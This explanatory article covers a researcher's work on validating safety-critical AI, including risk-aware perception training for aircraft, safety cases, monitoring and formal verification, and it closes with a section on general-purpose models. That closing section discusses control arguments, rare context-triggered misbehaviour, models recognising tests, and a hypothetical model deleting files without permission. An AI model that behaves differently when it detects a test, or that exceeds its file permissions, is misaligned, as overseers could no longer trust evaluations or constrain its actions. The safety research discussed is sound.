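The network still tries to be accurate, but where it can't avoid an error, it learns to err in the safer direction. The other is to collect more training images from states where an error would do the most harm. The weight of a state is

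w(s) = max over ε of ρ(s, ε) − ρ(s, 0)

which is the risk of the worst error minus the risk with no error. A pendulum that will fall whatever the controller does gets a low weight, since better perception cannot save it.

With 10,000 noisy training images, the risk penalty raised the pendulum's mean time to failure from 234 to 492 steps, in runs that ended after 500. In a separate test with only 50 training images, choosing them by risk raised it from 152 steps to the full 500 in all five trials. The risk penalty helped less at its most pessimistic setting, where mean time to failure dropped to 391 steps, probably because accurate perception would help in hardly any state if the worst always happened.

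For the aircraft test, Corso and colleagues trained a network to spot intruders in camera images. The only error they counted towards risk was a missed intruder, since a false alarm makes the system less efficient but, in their model, does not raise the risk of collision. The highest weights went to states with just enough time left to avoid a collision if the camera detects the intruder. They tested the detectors in 1,000 simulated encounters, all of which would end in an NMAC if neither aircraft reacted. (Here an NMAC means less than 50 metres of vertical and 100 metres of horizontal separation.)

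Choosing training images by risk reduced NMACs by 33% compared with the ordinary detector, and adding the risk penalty brought the reduction to 37%. The penalty alone helped only slightly. On a separate set of 1,000 images, with intruders spread evenly over the field of view, the detector trained with both techniques found 39% of the intruders, compared with 38% for the ordinary one, and was no more prone to false alarms. The two detectors had almost the same average accuracy despite the difference in NMACs, which is good evidence for Katz's view that perception should be judged by what happens in the closed loop.

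The size of the improvement is specific to the encounter model. The aircraft flew in straight lines at 45 to 55 metres per second and met nearly head-on, so the intruder was almost always within the camera's view. Real intruders turn and approach from the side, and training can't help a detector find an aircraft outside the camera's field of view. The method also assumes that errors depend only on the current state, which limits its use with perception systems that combine estimates over time. Katz listed errors that depend on past states as future work in her defence.

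Corso and colleagues write that their methods "do not represent safety guarantees" and that a system designed with them needs further testing and validation before deployment.

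## Safety cases and the wider AI safety debate

After finishing her doctorate, Katz gave a Stanford University webinar, *AI Safety*, on safety cases for AI systems that make high-stakes decisions in aviation, autonomous driving and finance. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Stanford aimed the webinar at people who develop these systems and people who decide whether to deploy them. Like her papers, it starts from the premise that traditional testing alone may not be enough.

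She was also listed as a guest lecturer in Stanford's course CS120, which covers reward functions, language model alignment, interpretability and the supervision of advanced AI. Her lecture, "Validation of AI Systems", was scheduled for 31 October 2024. Apart from the advice she and Corso gave regulators of autonomous systems at Edinburgh, she does not appear to have commented publicly on extinction risk, language model alignment or AI regulation. Any comparison between her methods and those subjects is therefore other people's interpretation of her work.

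### What a safety case contains

The developer typically writes the safety case before a major decision, such as whether to deploy a system. An independent third party then reviews it, and the decision-makers, who may be a company's board or a regulator, use it to decide. Nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles already use this process, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which proposes the same process for the most capable general-purpose models.

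Suppose a manufacturer wants the camera-guided aircraft from the taxi study to taxi without a pilot on one runway in clear daylight. The manufacturer's main claim is that the aircraft will not leave the runway. No single piece of evidence can support that claim, so the manufacturer divides it into narrower ones.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| With a small heading error at the start, the aircraft stays on the runway if the camera records only images the generator can make | Reachability proof | The equations of motion are accurate |
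| The generator can make almost every image the camera will record | Comparison with new images from the whole runway | The new images cover the conditions of use |
| Gusts and slippery patches rarely push the aircraft off the runway | Sampled runs in a more detailed simulator | Real gusts are no stronger or more frequent than simulated ones |
| The aircraft stops in time if the images become unfamiliar | Tests of the brakes and of the software that monitors the images | The tests include the kinds of unfamiliar image that occur in use |

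Katz and colleagues have produced the reachability proof. Their recall metric provides some initial evidence about the generator, although they computed it using the training images. The manufacturer would have to supply everything else.

When the assumptions are written down, a reviewer can tell which evidence a change affects. If the airport repaints its centre line, for example, the claim about the generator needs new evidence, but the brake tests do not need repeating.

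The safety case combines several methods because each misses some faults. If simulation and formal analysis each miss one fault in ten, and their misses are unrelated, only one fault in a hundred gets past both. But the two methods often share an environment model. If 5% of faults come from something the model leaves out, such as rain, both methods miss all of those, and together they miss slightly more than 5%. A second method catches many more of the faults the first missed if it relies on different assumptions, as a trial on a real runway would.

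Insurers can accept a risk and charge for it, so they need an estimate of the average loss more than a guaranteed maximum. Car insurers can draw on more than 30 billion claims records, but autonomous trucks and robots have almost none, according to Y Combinator's profile of Valgo, Katz's company. Valgo builds probabilistic models of routes, tasks and environments to make up for the missing data, but the models are hard to check with so few claims to compare them against.

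### The specification, explanations and monitoring

A safety case can also fail because its main claim is the wrong one. The algorithms in the textbook by Kochenderfer and colleagues cannot check whether a specification captures what the user wanted. For example, an aircraft that never moves satisfies "the aircraft never leaves the runway". The taxi study partly guards against this mistake with its second requirement, that the aircraft end up near the centre line. The collision avoidance table has a similar safeguard, a penalty for alerts, which discourages constant needless manoeuvres.

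When an algorithm finds a violation, the designer needs to know what caused it. The textbook covers this under explainability, and so does the Stanford validation course that Katz has taught. In an example from one of the course's lectures, random noise eventually knocks over a pole balanced on a moving cart, according to Summify's *Stanford AA228V I Validation of Safety Critical Systems I Explainability*. This is an automated summary that does not name the lecturer. The obvious way to find the noise responsible is to remove one disturbance at a time and see whether the pole still falls.

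This can give a misleading answer. Suppose there are two pushes, either of which would have knocked the pole over alone. Removing one changes nothing, because the other still topples the pole, so neither appears to matter. The lecture's alternative is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. It adds the disturbances one by one, in every possible order, and gives each disturbance the average change it makes to the outcome:

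φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(disturbances up to and including i) − v(disturbances before i)]

The sum runs over all n! orders of the n disturbances, and v is 1 if the pole falls and 0 if it stays up. With the two pushes, whichever comes first gets all the blame, so each push's average share is one half. But a run of 40 steps has 40! orders, about 8 × 10⁴⁷, so an analyst has to sample them at random.

Plotting the controller's action in every state is simpler, if the system has few enough variables. In the lecture's example, a network trained by imitation worked well in the middle of the state space but failed when noise pushed it into states its training data hardly covered, which suggests collecting more data there. The lecture also discussed finding concepts inside language models, such as a person's ethnicity, which a model may reconstruct even after a developer removes it from the input. It did not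 resolve how to connect such findings to formal verification.

Runtime monitoring, which the textbook also covers, can check whether the assumptions behind a safety case still hold once the system is in use. For the taxiing aircraft, a monitor could compare each camera image with those the generator can make and stop the aircraft if none is similar.

The threshold is hard to set. If the monitor receives one image a second and wrongly rejects one in a thousand, it stops the aircraft unnecessarily about every 17 minutes. Requiring three seconds of unfamiliar images before stopping would prevent most of these false alarms, but the aircraft would travel 15 metres in that time. The monitor would also need a better way to compare images than pixel distance.

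### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes a way to get similar guarantees for much more powerful systems. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Two of the co-authors, Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, discuss the proposal in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

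Katz's collision avoidance study has all three parts on a small scale. Its world model gives the probabilities of the aircraft's accelerations, its specification rules out a near mid-air collision (NMAC), and its verifier combines a neural network verification tool with dynamic programming. The resulting upper bound of 0.0605 on the probability of an NMAC is the kind of quantitative guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues want.

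But that calculation took ten days for a small set of networks with four inputs each. A developer could instead have a huge network write a plan or a short program, and verify that rather than the network. AI systems that are good at writing proofs would also help. With either approach, the developer would still need the world model and the specification.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that a proof about a world model concerns symbols and gives no certainty about physical events, and that the most worrying threats from AI are too complex to model. Proving that a DNA synthesiser will never make anything harmful, for example, would require a model that predicts what any sequence does in the human body.

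Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee is relative to the model, but reply that a model can represent uncertainty about the world, including uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. In the collision avoidance model, for example, an analyst could let the probability that an aircraft responds wrongly range from 0.1 to 0.4 instead of fixing it at 0.2. The analyst would then compute the bound for the worst value. This bound would probably be higher, but it would hold for any probability in that range.

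This answers Dickson where engineers know which quantities matter and can put limits on them, but is much less convincing elsewhere. Katz and colleagues needed a learned generator just to describe how 200 metres of runway look to a camera, and they could only estimate how much it left out. Allowing for more uncertainty would not have helped with rain unless someone had thought to include it.

### What carries over to general-purpose models

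Developers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots and software agents, have begun to write safety cases too. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues (2024) describe four arguments for such a case. A developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls are strong enough to prevent one, or that the model is trustworthy even though it could do harm. For much more powerful systems, the developer might defer to AI advisers that have proved credible.

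Anthropic's Sam Bowman assessed three of these arguments in his talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. He thought the models of the time were already capable enough to do "a decent amount of harm", which weakens the argument from inability. The argument from trustworthiness almost worked, because he was fairly convinced the models had no hidden malign intentions. But he could not rule out rare failures in which something in the context makes a model depart from its normal behaviour. He said developers knew what control would require but had not built all the infrastructure.

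Control is the closest of the four to Katz's approach. Both focus on the whole system, so an error matters less if another part catches it. Control covers the model, monitors and permissions, while Katz judges a perception system by whether the aircraft collides.

Failure probability estimation addresses Bowman's worry about rare failures. Three million test conversations without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that a model fails in at most one conversation in a million. If people had a hundred million conversations a day with it, up to a hundred of them could still fail.

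Even that limit assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones. A developer can model real use from its records of past conversations, much as engineers built an encounter model from radar data. But people find new uses for each new model, and some search for prompts that make it fail. A prompt that had a one-in-a-billion probability based on last year's records can become common once someone publishes it. Importance sampling doesn't solve this, since its weights depend on the same assumed distribution.

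Failures are also harder to define. A simulator can detect an NMAC by measuring two distances. Whether an answer about toxic chemicals is harmful may depend on who is asking and what they already know, so the developer needs a human or another model to grade it, and graders make mistakes. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is harmful and the grader wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. A million answers would then include about 100 harmful ones, but the grader would flag about 10,000 harmless ones. People can recheck the flagged answers, but they never see the harmful ones that the grader missed. Narrow rules for software agents, such as "never delete a file outside this folder", avoid most of this difficulty because a program can check whether the agent followed them.

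The cell-based proof is the hardest part of Katz's work to transfer to language models. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. No one can divide these prompts into cells the way Katz and colleagues divided altitudes and speeds, because changing a single word such as "not" can reverse a prompt's meaning.

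Falsification transfers much better. It needs only a way to run the system and recognise a failure, and a single harmful conversation proves that the model can fail. Developers already do this and call it red-teaming. As with aircraft, a search that finds no failures is only weak evidence that the system is safe.

A language model may behave differently during a test because its input can contain clues that it is being tested. This complication does not arise for the collision avoidance networks, which receive a few numbers, such as altitude and speed, that look the same in a simulator and in flight.

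Suppose an older model deletes files without permission in ten of a hundred test runs and its successor does so in only two. The successor also writes much more often that the situation looks like a test, so the lower figure could mean that it is safer, that it recognises tests more often, or both.

Running the same test more times would measure the rate of deletions more precisely but would not distinguish between these explanations. A developer could make tests harder to recognise as tests by building them from records of real use, but the situations that matter most for safety are probably rare in those records.
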